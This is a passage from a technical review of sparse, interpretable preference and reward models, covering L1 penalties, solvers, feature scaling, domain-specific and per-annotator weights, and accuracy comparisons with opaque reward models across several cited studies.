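Without a penalty, the model would reproduce the observed win rate q. The penalty lowers the predicted win rate by λ/p, which is larger for rarer features. At λ = 0.02, the predicted win rate for directness falls from 60% to about 56%, and its weight from 0.41 to 0.22. The predicted win rate for citing a source falls from 90% to 70%, and its weight from 2.20 to 0.85. Citing a source still has the larger weight, but its weight shrinks by 61%, compared with 45% for directness.

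The calculation is harder with real features because they overlap. Once directness has a nonzero weight, the model no longer predicts 50% on the pairs where directness differs, so the slopes of other features that vary in those pairs change too. A feature that would otherwise have a nonzero weight at some λ may stay at zero because another feature already accounts for the same choices.

### How a solver reaches exact zeros

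With hundreds of overlapping features there is no formula for the weights, so a program has to find them step by step. Proximal gradient descent is one of the simplest ways to do it. Each round has two steps. The first ignores the penalty and moves every weight downhill on the loss:

vⱼ = wⱼ − ηgⱼ,

where η is the step size. The second, called soft-thresholding, moves each result towards zero by ηλ and stops at zero if it would otherwise cross to the other side:

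new wⱼ = sign(vⱼ) · max(|vⱼ| − ηλ, 0).

With λ = 0.02, η = 1 and all weights starting at zero, the first downhill step raises the weight on directness to 0.045 and the weight on citing a source to 0.040, and soft-thresholding cuts these to 0.025 and 0.020. A third feature, "uses emojis", differs in another 30% of pairs and has a win rate of 52%. Its first step is only 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, less than the 0.02 that soft-thresholding subtracts, so its weight returns to exactly zero and stays there in every later round. The other two weights grow until they settle at 0.22 and 0.85, where each downhill step is the same size as the cut that follows, which is the condition gⱼ = −λ again.

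Another common method, cyclical coordinate descent, adjusts one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. The widely used R package glmnet works this way.

Researchers usually fit the model at many values of λ. They start at the smallest λ for which all weights are zero, which is the largest slope |gⱼ| in the all-zero model, and then lower it. As *Penalized negative binomial models for modeling an overdispersed count outcome* explains, glmnet uses 100 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, while the glmpath package looks for the values at which a feature enters or leaves. Each solution is a good starting point for the next, so computing the whole path takes much less work than fitting each model from scratch.

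In the two-feature example, directness enters first, at λ = 0.045. Citing a source enters at 0.040 and has the larger weight by about 0.039. The order in which features enter is therefore a poor guide to how strongly each one affects a pair in which it differs. When features overlap, a positive weight can also shrink back to zero as λ falls and a better feature enters.

### Changing the units changes the list

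The penalty applies to the size of a weight, which depends on the units of its feature. If a researcher recodes citing a source from 1 and −1 to 2 and −2, the feature needs only half the weight to make the same predictions, so its penalty is halved. Recoding would therefore change the predictions of a penalised regression, though not those of an unpenalised one.

Many researchers standardise their features to put them on a common scale. In the mirrored data each feature averages zero, and its square averages p, so its standard deviation is √p. Dividing by √p multiplies the slope by 1/√p, and the threshold becomes

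√p·|q − ½|.

This gives 0.067 for directness and 0.126 for citing a source, so the rare strong feature now enters first. The table compares the two versions as λ falls, with weights from the standardised fit converted back to the original coding so that all four columns use the same units.

| λ | Directness, original coding | Source, original coding | Directness, standardised | Source, standardised |
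|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| 0.042 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| 0.020 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.41 | 2.20 |

A researcher who wanted to report a single feature would choose directness in the first version and citing a source in the second, even though both versions use the same people's choices. Neither answer is wrong, because directness decides more pairs, while citing a source has more influence on the pairs where it appears.

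In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson (2025) studies this effect for features coded 0 or 1. He shows that the share of ones directly influences the estimated weights, by an amount that depends on both the scaling and the penalty. For the lasso, dividing each feature by its variance instead of its standard deviation reduces the problem. In the two-feature example, the variance is p, and dividing by it turns the threshold into |q − ½|, which no longer depends on how common the feature is.

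Larsson notes that this remedy increases the variance of the estimates. If a feature differs in only three of 2,800 pairs, and the response with more of it wins all three, that is weak evidence that the feature matters, since three tosses of a fair coin all match a quarter of the time. Yet the feature's win rate is 100% and its threshold after dividing by the variance is 0.5, so it would enter the model before directness or citing a source. The penalty's bias against rare features protects against such flukes in the original coding, where the feature's threshold is about 0.0005 and it would stay out at any reasonable λ.

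Calderon and colleagues do not rescale their codings before the regression. Since irrelevant concepts are coded 0, a concept that applies to few prompts has a low prevalence and needs a high win rate to get a nonzero weight. If "cites a source" were missing from their list, it might be because sources have no effect or because few responses differ on them. With the score coding, differences can run from −6 to 6, so the spread of the ratings also matters. A concept on which Gemini spreads its ratings widely needs a smaller weight, and so incurs a smaller penalty, than one it rates only in the middle of the scale.

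### Ridge, elastic net and best-subset selection

The ridge, or L2, penalty replaces the absolute weights with their squares, for instance (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ². Its slope, λwⱼ, approaches zero as the weight does, while the slope of the L1 penalty stays at λ however small the weight is. Under ridge, even the slightest imbalance in the data therefore moves a weight off zero. At λ = 0.05 in the original coding, the L1 penalty sets both example weights to zero, while ridge gives directness a weight of 0.28 and citing a source 0.54. Ridge is useful for prediction when many features each matter a little, but it leaves all 624 concepts on the list.

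Prevalence also affects ridge regression. The ridge solution satisfies p(q − σ(β)) = λβ, so a rarer feature's weight shrinks more. For ridge, dividing the feature by its standard deviation is enough to remove p from the equation, which agrees with Larsson's finding.

The elastic net combines the two penalties. In the form glmnet uses, it adds

λ Σⱼ (α|wⱼ| + ½(1 − α)wⱼ²),

where α runs from 0 for pure ridge to 1 for pure L1. A weight is zero when |gⱼ| ≤ αλ, so the elastic net also removes features, and the ridge part shrinks those that remain a little further. Its main attraction is how it treats features that largely repeat each other. As *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* describes it, the lasso picks one of a correlated group and ignores the rest, ridge pulls their weights towards each other, and the elastic net does some of both. For near-synonyms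 such as "Helpfulness" and "Usefulness", this choice can decide whether a reader sees one name or two.

A model with fewer features does not necessarily predict worse. *Modelling of the breadth of expression from promoter architectures* cites a comparison on lung cancer data in which the lasso used fewer genes than ridge and predicted about as well. For preferences, the trade-off between the number of features and accuracy depends on the data and on how the researcher chooses λ.

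Best-subset selection, or an L0 constraint, is a more direct way to get a short list of features. It limits the number of non-zero weights but not their size, so it doesn't shrink the weights it keeps, and the features' units don't affect which ones it selects. If the two-feature example allowed only one feature, best-subset selection would choose citing a source, which lowers the average loss by 0.037, compared with 0.009 for directness. In the original coding, the L1 penalty selects directness first because selection depends on the slope of the loss at zero weight, not on how much each feature could eventually improve the fit.

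Best-subset selection is hard to compute. Trying every set of ten from Calderon and colleagues' 75 shared concepts would require fitting about 830 billion regressions. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, describe the problem as intractable in general and use this method only as a theoretical benchmark. The L1 penalty is the closest convex substitute for best-subset selection, and solvers can handle it quickly even with thousands of features.

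### Removing the shrinkage

In the L1 penalty, λ controls both which features are kept and how much their weights shrink. It has to be fairly large to exclude features that look useful only by chance, but a large λ also shrinks the weights of features that matter. To remove this shrinkage, the researcher can refit the model, first running the penalised regression to choose the features and then fitting a logistic regression without the penalty on those features alone. At λ = 0.02, the first stage drops the emoji feature, and the second stage restores the weight on directness to 0.41 and the weight on citing a source to 2.20.

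Refitting can also bring back the extreme weights that shrinkage prevented. If the side with a rare feature won all five of the pairs in which that feature differed, and the first stage kept the feature, ordinary regression would push its weight toward infinity. A small ridge penalty in the second stage prevents this. Refitting on the same pairs also produces standard errors that will understate the uncertainty in the weights, because the first stage chose features that did well in this dataset. Using half of the pairs to choose features and the other half to estimate weights avoids this, but leaves less data for each step.

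Calderon and colleagues retrain their regression after choosing the penalty strengths, but they don't describe refitting it without the penalty, so the weights in their explanations are shrunken. They report that the total weight on each concept is below 0.25 in absolute value. In the comparative coding, a concept with a weight of 0.25 would raise a 50% chance to about 56%. The weights are small partly because of shrinkage and partly because the weight is spread over many overlapping concepts that account for the same choices.

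### Why Adam misses zero

Calderon and colleagues fit their regression with Adam, an optimiser designed for neural networks. Adam moves each weight according to a running average of its recent gradients, divided by their typical size. It has no soft-thresholding step, so it almost never sets a weight to exactly zero.

Plain gradient descent can fail to set an irrelevant feature's weight to exactly zero. Suppose a feature has no effect on the loss and its weight is 0.013. With λ = 0.02 and a step size of 0.5, the penalty moves the weight by 0.01 at each step. The weight goes to 0.003, overshoots to −0.007, and then alternates between those two values indefinitely. Soft-thresholding would also move it to 0.003, but the next step would set it to zero and keep it there. *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the absolute value has no unique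 slope at zero, a property that proximal methods can use and ordinary gradient descent cannot.

Adam's averaging smooths the movement but doesn't solve the problem. *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) analyses Adam in a simplified case where only the penalty acts on a weight, and proves that a random starting value has zero probability of leading to an exact zero.

*Stochastic Training of Neural Networks via Successive Convex Approximations* (2017) notes that ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs a thresholding step afterward. Another option is to apply soft-thresholding at every update. However, large networks train on small random batches of data, whose noise can move a weight off zero again. For such networks, *Make ℓ1 Regularization Effective in Training Sparse CNN* (2018) recommends a method that thresholds an average of all past gradients rather than relying on the latest batch.

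*spred* (Ziyin and Wang, 2022) replaces the L1 penalty with a smooth one. It writes each weight as a product, w = uv, and applies a ridge penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v²) to the two factors. For any given w, this penalty is smallest when u and v are equal in size, where it equals λ|w|. An ordinary optimiser can therefore solve the L1 problem without having to handle the kink in |w| at zero. Weights that should be zero shrink steadily towards it, but a program still needs a tiny cutoff below which it treats them as zero.

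A preference regression with 624 features and a few thousand pairs is small enough for a proximal or coordinate-descent solver to use all the data at every step and return weights that are exactly zero. Someone who has already fitted the model with Adam can set the smallest weights to zero, refit the others with the penalty on, and check that |gⱼ| ≤ λ for each weight set to zero.

Calderon and colleagues plot the number of non-zero weights at different penalty strengths but don't report a cutoff below which a weight counts as zero. For human preferences, the number of shared concepts with non-zero weights falls from 52 of 75 to 6 as the penalty on them rises sixteenfold. If the researchers had treated only exact zeros as zero after running Adam, nearly all 75 weights should have stayed non-zero at every setting. They probably used an unreported cutoff or thresholding step, and the number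 of concepts selected depends partly on that choice.

Their penalty values are also hard to interpret. The published objective sums the loss over all pairs, while the formula above averages it. With a sum, a shared concept that has just one more win than losses has a slope of at least 0.5 when all weights are zero. The list of 6 comes from a penalty of 0.125, which is unlikely to have removed so many concepts if the loss were summed, so their code probably averages it in some way. Anyone copying a value of λ from one program to another should first check whether each sums or averages the loss, because with 2,800 pairs a penalty of 0.02 on the average is equivalent to 56 on the sum.

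### How much data sparsity saves

A short list is easier to read, and it may also take fewer preference pairs to estimate. Yao and colleagues work out how many fewer, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features with only k non-zero weights. They also assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar one, such as Thurstone's. They measure error as the squared difference between the estimated and true reward gaps, averaged over the pairs in the data.

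| Method | Error is at most proportional to | What the features must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit to all d features | d/n | No sparsity assumed |
| Best subset of k features | k log(d/k)/n | No exact redundancy among any 2k features |
| L1 penalty | √(k log(d)/n) | No condition on correlations |
| L1 penalty | k log(d)/n | Relevant features not too entangled with others |

No method can improve on the second row by more than a constant factor. If 20 of 624 concepts matter, k log(d/k) is about 69, so the error depends on 69 rather than 624. Ignoring constants, the same accuracy would take about a ninth as many preference pairs. The total number of concepts enters only through a logarithm, so a researcher can add many candidates without needing many more labels.

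The L1 penalty nearly matches this rate if the features meet a restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly requires that no combination of the other features closely approximates the relevant ones. Otherwise, only the slower rate in the third row is guaranteed, and halving the error can take four times as many pairs instead of twice as many. Having both "Accuracy" and "Factuality" in the feature list is likely to make this condition harder to meet.

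The condition matters more for explanation than for prediction. When it holds, Yao and colleagues can also bound the error in the weights. Without it, their guarantee covers only the predicted reward gaps, so a model could predict well with the wrong weights. Neither guarantee ensures that the features with non-zero weights are the k that truly matter.

The theory also implies that the penalty strength should be proportional to √(log(d)/n), and the zero condition explains why. A feature with no real effect still has a small slope by chance. For a feature that differs in 45% of 2,800 pairs, this slope is typically about 0.006. Among 624 such features, the largest slope would be about 0.02, so λ must be about that large to keep all their weights at zero. Quadrupling the number of pairs, n, would halve the noise and the penalty needed, while ten times as many features, d, would raise the largest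 chance slope by only about a fifth.

The guarantees are too loose to determine how many pairs to collect. Yao and colleagues give constants for the Bradley–Terry model when no true reward gap exceeds 1. With k = 20 relevant features out of d = 624 and n = 2,800 pairs, the faster L1 guarantee allows a squared error of about 350, which is worse than predicting a gap of zero for every pair. Lowering that bound to 1 would take about a million pairs. The theory is useful mainly for showing how the error changes with k, d and n.

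In simulations with 100 features and randomly chosen non-zero weights, Yao and colleagues found that the L1 penalty beat an unpenalised fit, most clearly when few features mattered and data were scarce. As the number of pairs, n, increased from 10 to 100,000, the best λ they found fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts.

They then used two real preference datasets, SHP, which is the source of Calderon and colleagues' Reddit domains, and a set of human choices between machine-written responses. In one test they froze a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and fitted weights only to the 2,048 numbers it computes just before its output. They set λ to 0.5/√n without tuning it. The penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3 percentage points. On the machine-written responses, about 92 features (4.5%) had non-zero weights with 800 pairs, and about 154 (7.5%) with 3,200. The percentages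 were similar on SHP.

The comparison model had no L1 penalty, and a regression with 2,048 features and 800 pairs overfits badly without one. A well-tuned ridge penalty might have produced much of the same gain, which would mean the gain came from shrinking the weights, not from selecting a few of them. The sparsity assumption also remains unproven, because the number of selected features grew with the data. If a fixed set of about 90 features determined people's choices, that number should eventually stop growing. Two sample sizes are too few to show whether it does, especially since λ was halved between them.

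When Yao and colleagues trained whole language models and penalised only the last layer, the gains were smaller. Across three models and two datasets, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.3 points, for example from 68.4% to 69.4% for the largest model on the machine-written responses. These figures are for the penalty strength, out of 13 tried, that gave the highest average accuracy. The unpenalised model had only one setting, so part of the gain may be luck. But Yao and colleagues report that the penalised versions of the two smaller models did better over a wide range of strengths.

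The features in these experiments are unnamed internal values of a language model, so a list of the 92 selected ones explains nothing to a reader. Sparsity also depends on which features the researcher starts with. People's choices could depend on a few named concepts and still require hundreds of these internal values to predict, or the reverse. The experiments support using an L1 penalty when labels are scarce, but they don't show that a few readable concepts account for most of what people prefer.

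## Weights that differ between domains and between people

A regression with one list of weights assumes that a concept matters equally for every kind of prompt and every person. Calderon and colleagues give the counterexample of "Concealment", which matters when a model answers questions about crime or safety but hardly at all when it suggests recipes. If responses to both kinds of prompt differed on this concept, a single weight would be too small for the crime and safety questions and too large for the recipes.

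Even the direction of a preference can differ between datasets. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets, because features from separate SAEs cannot be compared directly. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. A single weight fitted to a mixture of these three datasets could be near zero, and an L1 penalty could then remove the joke feature from the model even though jokes affect choices in all three.

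### A shared weight and a correction for each domain

The obvious remedy is to fit a separate regression for each domain, but this leaves little data for each one. Calderon and colleagues have about 350 training pairs per domain and roughly 170 concepts that could have a weight there. Their hierarchical multi-domain regression therefore splits the weights for domain d into two parts:

β(d) = b + s(d).

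The vector b applies in every domain, and s(d) is a correction for domain d. Only the 75 shared concepts can have a weight in b. Each other concept can have a weight only in the corrections for the domains where Gemini found it. If a new pair comes from an unknown domain, the model uses b alone.

Write L_d(w) for the logistic loss of weights w on the pairs from domain d. The model chooses b and all the corrections together to minimise

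Σ_d [L_d(b + s(d)) + α L_d(b)] + λ_b Σⱼ |bⱼ| + λ_s Σ_d Σⱼ |sⱼ(d)|.

The first loss measures how well the full weights predict choices in each domain. The second measures how well b predicts the same choices without any correction. Without the second loss, b could take any values that lowered the penalty on the corrections, and might then predict poorly by itself in a new domain. Calderon and colleagues set α to 1/8, one over the number of domains, so the second loss counts for an eighth as much as the first.

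The last two terms are separate L1 penalties, one on the shared weights and one on the corrections. A concept can therefore have a shared weight and no corrections, corrections in one or two domains and no shared weight, or both.

### How the penalties divide an effect

Suppose there are two domains, safety and recipes, and one concept, "warns about risks". In each domain, the two responses differ on this concept in half of the pairs. In safety, the response with more warnings wins 80% of those pairs. The table shows the fitted weights for three possible win rates in recipes, with λ_b = 0.10, λ_s = 0.08 and each domain's loss averaged over its pairs. The last column adds the second loss, with α = 1/2 because there are two domains.

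| Win rate in recipes | Weights when α = 0 | Weights when α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | shared 0.85, no corrections | shared 1.01, no corrections |
| 50% | safety 0.58 | shared 0.22, safety 0.35 |
| 20% | safety 0.58, recipes −0.58 | safety 0.58, recipes −0.58 |

When warnings help equally in both domains, a unit of shared weight adds 0.10 to the penalty, while a unit of correction in each domain would add 0.16 in total, so the model uses the shared weight. If λ_b were above 0.16 and α were 0, the model would instead use two equal corrections, and a reader would mistake one common effect for two domain effects.

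When warnings help only in safety, a correction there has a penalty of 0.08 per unit, while a shared weight has a penalty of 0.10 and the same effect on safety predictions, so with α = 0 the model uses only the correction. The second loss pushes the shared weight b above zero, because the best prediction made without the domain is between 50% and 80%. The full model then gives the response with more warnings a 55.5% chance of being preferred in recipes, although warnings have no effect there. A positive shared weight therefore doesn't prove that a concept matters in every domain.

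The same comparison of costs works for more domains. Suppose a concept deserves the same weight in k of D domains and no weight in the others. Leaving aside the second loss, a shared weight is cheaper only if

k > (D + λ_b/λ_s)/2.

A domain where the concept's value is always 0 doesn't count towards D, since its weight there never affects a prediction. Calderon and colleagues set λ_b to 0.25 and λ_s to 0.0625, a ratio of 4, for the charts that show their explanations. They chose this setting to put more emphasis on domain effects. They describe the change as an increase in λ_s, but the value that differs from their other experiments is λ_b, which is twice as large. If all eight domains count, k must be above 6 at this ratio for a shared weight to have the lower penalty, so an effect present in five of the eight could appear mostly as five separate domain effects. The largest ratio they tried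 is 8, at which a shared weight never has the lower penalty and only the second loss encourages using one. This helps to explain why just 6 shared concepts remained at that setting when they explained human preferences.

### What the domain weights add to accuracy

Calderon and colleagues compare the hierarchical model with three simpler ones. The first has only shared weights, and the second fits each domain separately. The third, which takes the name "dirty model" from earlier work by Jalali and co-authors, has shared weights and corrections but no second loss. For each model, they chose among nine penalty settings.

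The in-domain results are averages over 25 random splits, each with 2,800 pairs from all eight domains for training and 400 others for testing. The out-of-domain results come from leaving out one domain at a time and predicting its choices using only the shared weights. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the twelve preference mechanisms.

| Model | Comparative coding, in-domain | Comparative coding, out-of-domain | Score coding, in-domain | Score coding, out-of-domain |
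|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| Shared weights only | 77.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 76.6 |
| Separate weights per domain | 77.9 | – | 76.6 | – |
| Dirty model | 78.3 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

The hierarchical model has the highest average in every column, but the differences are tiny. It beats shared weights alone by 0.7 points, or about 22 of the 3,200 pairs, and with the score coding by only 0.1 points, or about three pairs. Removing the second loss has the clearest effect, lowering out-of-domain accuracy by 1.3 points with the comparative coding, though by only 0.4 with the score coding.

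The hierarchical model improves in-domain results far more for human preferences than for any of the other eleven mechanisms. For human preferences, it beats shared weights by 3.2 points with the comparative coding (65.5% against 62.3%). The average gain for the eleven LLM judges and reward models is less than half a point. One likely reason is that each judge is the same model in every domain, while the "human preference" data come from film fans on one forum, cooks on another, and GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. Some of the apparent differences between topics may therefore be differences between the groups who voted.

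The gains for particular domains also depend on the coding. With the comparative coding, domain corrections improve predictions of human choices by 5.8 points in software and 6.4 in book and film recommendations. With the score coding, they worsen predictions by 0.8 points in software and make no difference in book and film recommendations. The gains in food (5.0 and 4.2 points) and UltraFeedback (4.5 and 4.4) are similar under both codings, which makes them more believable.

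The safety domain, PKU, needs its own weights, though this is not visible in the averages. When Calderon and colleagues left PKU out of training and predicted its choices with shared weights, accuracy for the eleven judges and reward models was on average 5.8 points lower than when PKU was included. Leaving out food lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The data therefore show the contrast between safety and recipes that motivated the model, although with the score coding the loss for PKU is only about 2 points. For most other domains, shared weights do nearly as well, and the corrections are mainly useful for showing which concepts are particular to a domain.

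### Weights for individual annotators

People can disagree even about the same pair of responses. Movva and colleagues study this on Community Alignment, the only one of their seven datasets with enough labels per annotator. For feature j and annotator a, they use

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βⱼₐ zⱼ + γℓ),

where zⱼ is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is now the intercept. The annotator's weight βⱼₐ comes from a bell curve with mean βⱼ and standard deviation τⱼ. The mean is the dataset's overall preference, and τⱼ measures how much annotators differ.

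The first step fits a separate regression for each annotator. The resulting weights vary partly because people differ and partly because each estimate is noisy, so a second step estimates τⱼ, which measures how much the weight on feature j varies beyond what the noise can explain. When the annotators were split into two random halves, the two rankings of features by τⱼ had a correlation of 0.77, so the ranking is fairly stable.

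Annotators differ most on whether information should be presented in prose or in a bulleted list. The feature for prose has an average weight of −0.37, so most annotators prefer lists, but its τ is 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. This estimate corresponds to the share of the bell curve above zero (about 19% with the rounded figures) rather than a count of people, so the true share could be quite different if annotators formed two distinct groups.

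At the other extreme, avoiding the subject of food has an average weight of 0.02 and a τ of 0.07. About 39% of that bell curve lies below zero, so annotators are more evenly split on it than on lists, but hardly any of them have a strong preference. Movva and colleagues therefore rank features by τ rather than by how evenly annotators split.

Some preferences also vary between demographic groups. The preference for lists varies with age, education and gender, and the preference about mentioning environmental sustainability varies with country and politics. The published p-values are evidence that these differences aren't due to chance, but they don't measure how large the differences are.

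### Personalising one weight and leaving the rest alone

To personalise predictions, Movva and colleagues first fit a global model to annotators with fewer than 100 labels each. For every other annotator, they then learn an offset to the global weight from between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations and test on the rest. A ridge penalty, set by τ, pulls the offset towards zero. Roughly, the personal weight moves from the global weight towards the annotator's own estimate by a fraction

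τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of that estimate. Suppose an annotator's own conversations suggest a weight of 0.47 for prose, with a standard error of 0.42. With τ also 0.42, the personal weight ends up halfway between −0.37 and 0.47, at 0.05. For the food feature, with a τ of 0.07, equally noisy evidence would move the weight only 3% of the way. The method therefore adapts quickly on features that divide people and barely at all on the others.

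Personalising only the preference for prose or lists, which changes one number per person, gave a small improvement in AUC of up to 1.1% with 16 conversations. With fewer conversations, choosing those whose responses differed most on this feature gave larger gains than choosing at random.

A developer can limit personalisation in this way because each feature has its own weight in the sum. An offset δ on feature j adds exactly δzⱼ to the difference in reward between the two responses, so it doesn't change the prediction for any pair where zⱼ is zero. An SAE feature is zero for most pairs. The developer can therefore let users have paragraphs instead of lists while keeping the weights on political features the same for everyone, which Movva and colleagues suggest as a way to avoid echo chambers. Fine-tuning an opaque reward model on someone's choices doesn't guarantee this separation. If that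 person preferred list-formatted answers that also shared a political view, the model might learn either preference or both.

The guarantee covers the feature's numerical value, not its name. Names fit SAE features only loosely, so a feature called "narrative prose" could also respond to other differences, and the personal offset would apply to those too. The developer, not the L1 penalty, chooses which features to personalise, and the ridge penalty then gives almost everyone a non-zero offset on them. Most annotators have too few labels to personalise many features at once, so Movva and colleagues could not test how well the method works beyond a few.

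### Letting the prompt choose the weights

Calderon and colleagues need to know each pair's domain in advance. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, train a reward model that works out from the prompt which weights to use. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that it has several small predictors, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one counts. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

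r(x, y) = Σₖ πₖ(x) wₖ·h(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is a list of internal values from an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model, whose weights stay fixed. Each expert k has a list of weights wₖ, and a small neural network called the router assigns that expert a share πₖ(x) between 0 and 1. For any one prompt, the model is still a weighted sum of the values in h(x, y), with weights Σₖ πₖ(x) wₖ. It blends a new list of weights for every prompt, whereas Calderon and colleagues look up the weights for a domain.

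An L1 penalty on the router's shares would have no effect, because they are positive and always add up to 1. Wang and colleagues instead penalise their entropy, which is 0 when one expert has the entire share and, after scaling, 1 when all shares are equal. For a question about why an atomic shell holds at most 18 electrons, the router gives one of five experts a 97% share, and the scaled entropy is about 0.10. A second penalty makes the router use all the experts across a batch of prompts, since it could otherwise send every prompt to the same expert. A third discourages experts from making similar judgements. The model is sparse in the number of experts it uses for a prompt, but each expert can still give weight to every internal value.

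Wang and colleagues trained five experts on Reddit pairs without topic labels, then labeled each expert with the most common topic (academic, professional, cooking or fiction) among the 50 validation prompts it matched most strongly. On test prompts, 84.8% of an expert's 50 strongest matches belonged to its topic, compared with 60.8% for the same architecture without the three penalties. But the penalties lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, about the same as the 70.7% of a reward model with a single weight list. On a broader dataset, accuracy was 84.8% without the penalties, 83.8% with them and 83.5% with a single weight list. Prompt-dependent weights therefore improved accuracy by one or two points, and the penalties that made the experts easier to describe removed most or all of that gain. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss on the Reddit data to the router, which often fails to choose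 the best expert for broad topics.

The separated experts were much easier to adapt. Wang and colleagues froze them and retrained only the router on 50 examples that favoured a particular quality, such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy over seven qualities rose from 46.3% to 72.1%, compared with a rise from 43.9% to 53.5% for the version without the penalties. Both started below 50% because, for several of these qualities, the preferred response is often the one that a general reward model scores lower. This also left unusual room for improvement. On PersonalLLM, a test of adaptation to individual users, the gain was only 2.5 points, though the version without the penalties lost 0.7 points. This gain is fairer to compare with the 1.1% that Movva and colleagues got from a single feature, although the two studies use different data and measures.

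This flexibility makes the model harder to read. A language model writes a description of each expert, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", based on the prompts that expert handles. The descriptions show when an expert is used but not what it rewards, because its weights apply to internal values that have no names. A reader could learn that a question about garlic went to the cooking expert without learning whether that expert rewards short answers or penalizes jokes. The router is also a neural network, so a reader can see which expert it chose but not why. In a hierarchical regression on named concepts, the domain label determines the correction, and each weight in the correction applies to a named quality of the response.

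A router could instead choose between weight lists over readable features, which would combine the two approaches. Movva and colleagues mention prompt-dependent feature weights as future work. One of their tests, which gives an idea of the possible gain, added interactions between prompt and response to a regression on unnamed embedding values. Average AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, but on HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674. With 32 features and five experts, a reader would have 160 weights to examine instead of 32.

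## Accuracy compared with opaque reward models

Separate weights for domains or annotators raise the accuracy of a white-box preference model by a few points at most. The accuracy gap between white-box and opaque models can be much larger, but its size differs between the two main studies. In Calderon and colleagues, the hierarchical regression predicts human preferences about as well as the best opaque system they tried. In Movva and colleagues, readable features give about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that a fine-tuned reward model gives. Much of this difference probably comes from how many labeled pairs the opaque models were trained on.

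### A tie on human preferences

Calderon and colleagues train the regression on 2,800 pairs in each of the 25 random splits described above and compare it with 24 opaque configurations. Most of these are LLM judges with different prompts, some are language models that they fine-tuned on the same training pairs, and two are the reward models QRM and Skywork, used as released. A judge that changes its choice when the responses are swapped gets half a point for that pair, the same as a guess would earn on average.

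The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the regression and the most informative of the models compared with it. The forum column averages the five Reddit domains and the Stack Overflow software domain.

| Model | Six forum domains | UltraFeedback | PKU (safety) | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, comparative coding | 65.2 | 71.6 | 61.0 | 65.5 |
| Regression, score coding | 66.5 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
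| Gemini-1.5-Flash, eight prompts with ten examples each | 65.8 | 70.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 66.7 | 64.5 | 60.4 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 62.3 | 73.9 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro, no examples | 62.9 | 73.4 | 61.5 | 64.0 |
| Skywork | 55.5 | 73.5 | 60.1 | 58.3 |
| QRM | 54.3 | 71.3 | 64.0 | 57.7 |

The accuracies in the first four rows are too close to rank. The dataset has only 3,200 pairs for training and testing combined, so the margin of error is at least ±1.6 points, and the fine-tuned models have results from only five splits. Calderon and colleagues write at one point that their model outperforms all the alternatives, but the results support their other statement, that it is comparable to the strongest.

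The opaque models also had different amounts of labeled data. The Gemini-1.5-Flash ensemble takes a majority vote over eight prompts, so it used at most 80 labeled pairs, and GPT-4o was given none, while the regression was trained on 2,800. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.0% to 63.6% and Llama-3.1's from 62.8% to 61.4%. The fine-tuned Llama was trained on the same 2,800 pairs as the regression, which is a small number for a model with eight billion parameters. Five smaller language models fine-tuned on the same data reached only 57% to 61% accuracy.

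The regression also relies on an opaque model, because Gemini-1.5-Pro rates every concept. When asked directly which response is better, Gemini-1.5-Pro is right 64.0% of the time. Having it rate concepts instead, and learning their weights from labels, therefore adds 1.5 to 2 percentage points. If the concept ratings reflect Gemini's overall judgement of which response is better, much of the regression's 66% accuracy may come from that judgement.

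Predicting the preference for a new pair takes a lot of computation, because Gemini has to read the definitions of all the relevant concepts and rate the responses on each. Calderon and colleagues say that the regression needs more computation than a judge with a simple prompt. They included the eight-prompt ensemble partly to compare the regression with a method that needs a similar amount.

All the opaque systems in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier. A current judge might well beat 66%, but a current model might also supply better concept ratings for the white-box model, so the two approaches could remain tied or either could become more accurate.

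### The uneven contest with QRM and Skywork

The regression is seven to eight points more accurate than the two reward models, QRM and Skywork. This is the largest gap in the table but the least informative, because the regression was trained on about 350 pairs from each test domain and the reward models had no training on these domains. On forum votes, the reward models' accuracy is little better than chance.

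Forum users have unusual preferences. Movva and colleagues found that on Reddit, offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance raises a comment's win rate by 10 percentage points, and using slang raises it by 7. A reward model trained to score chatbot responses is unlikely to learn either preference.

The results reverse on the two datasets of chatbot responses. Skywork beats the better version of the regression on UltraFeedback, by 73.5% to 71.6%, and QRM beats it on PKU, by 64.0% to 61.0%. GPT-4o beats it on both without any training examples.

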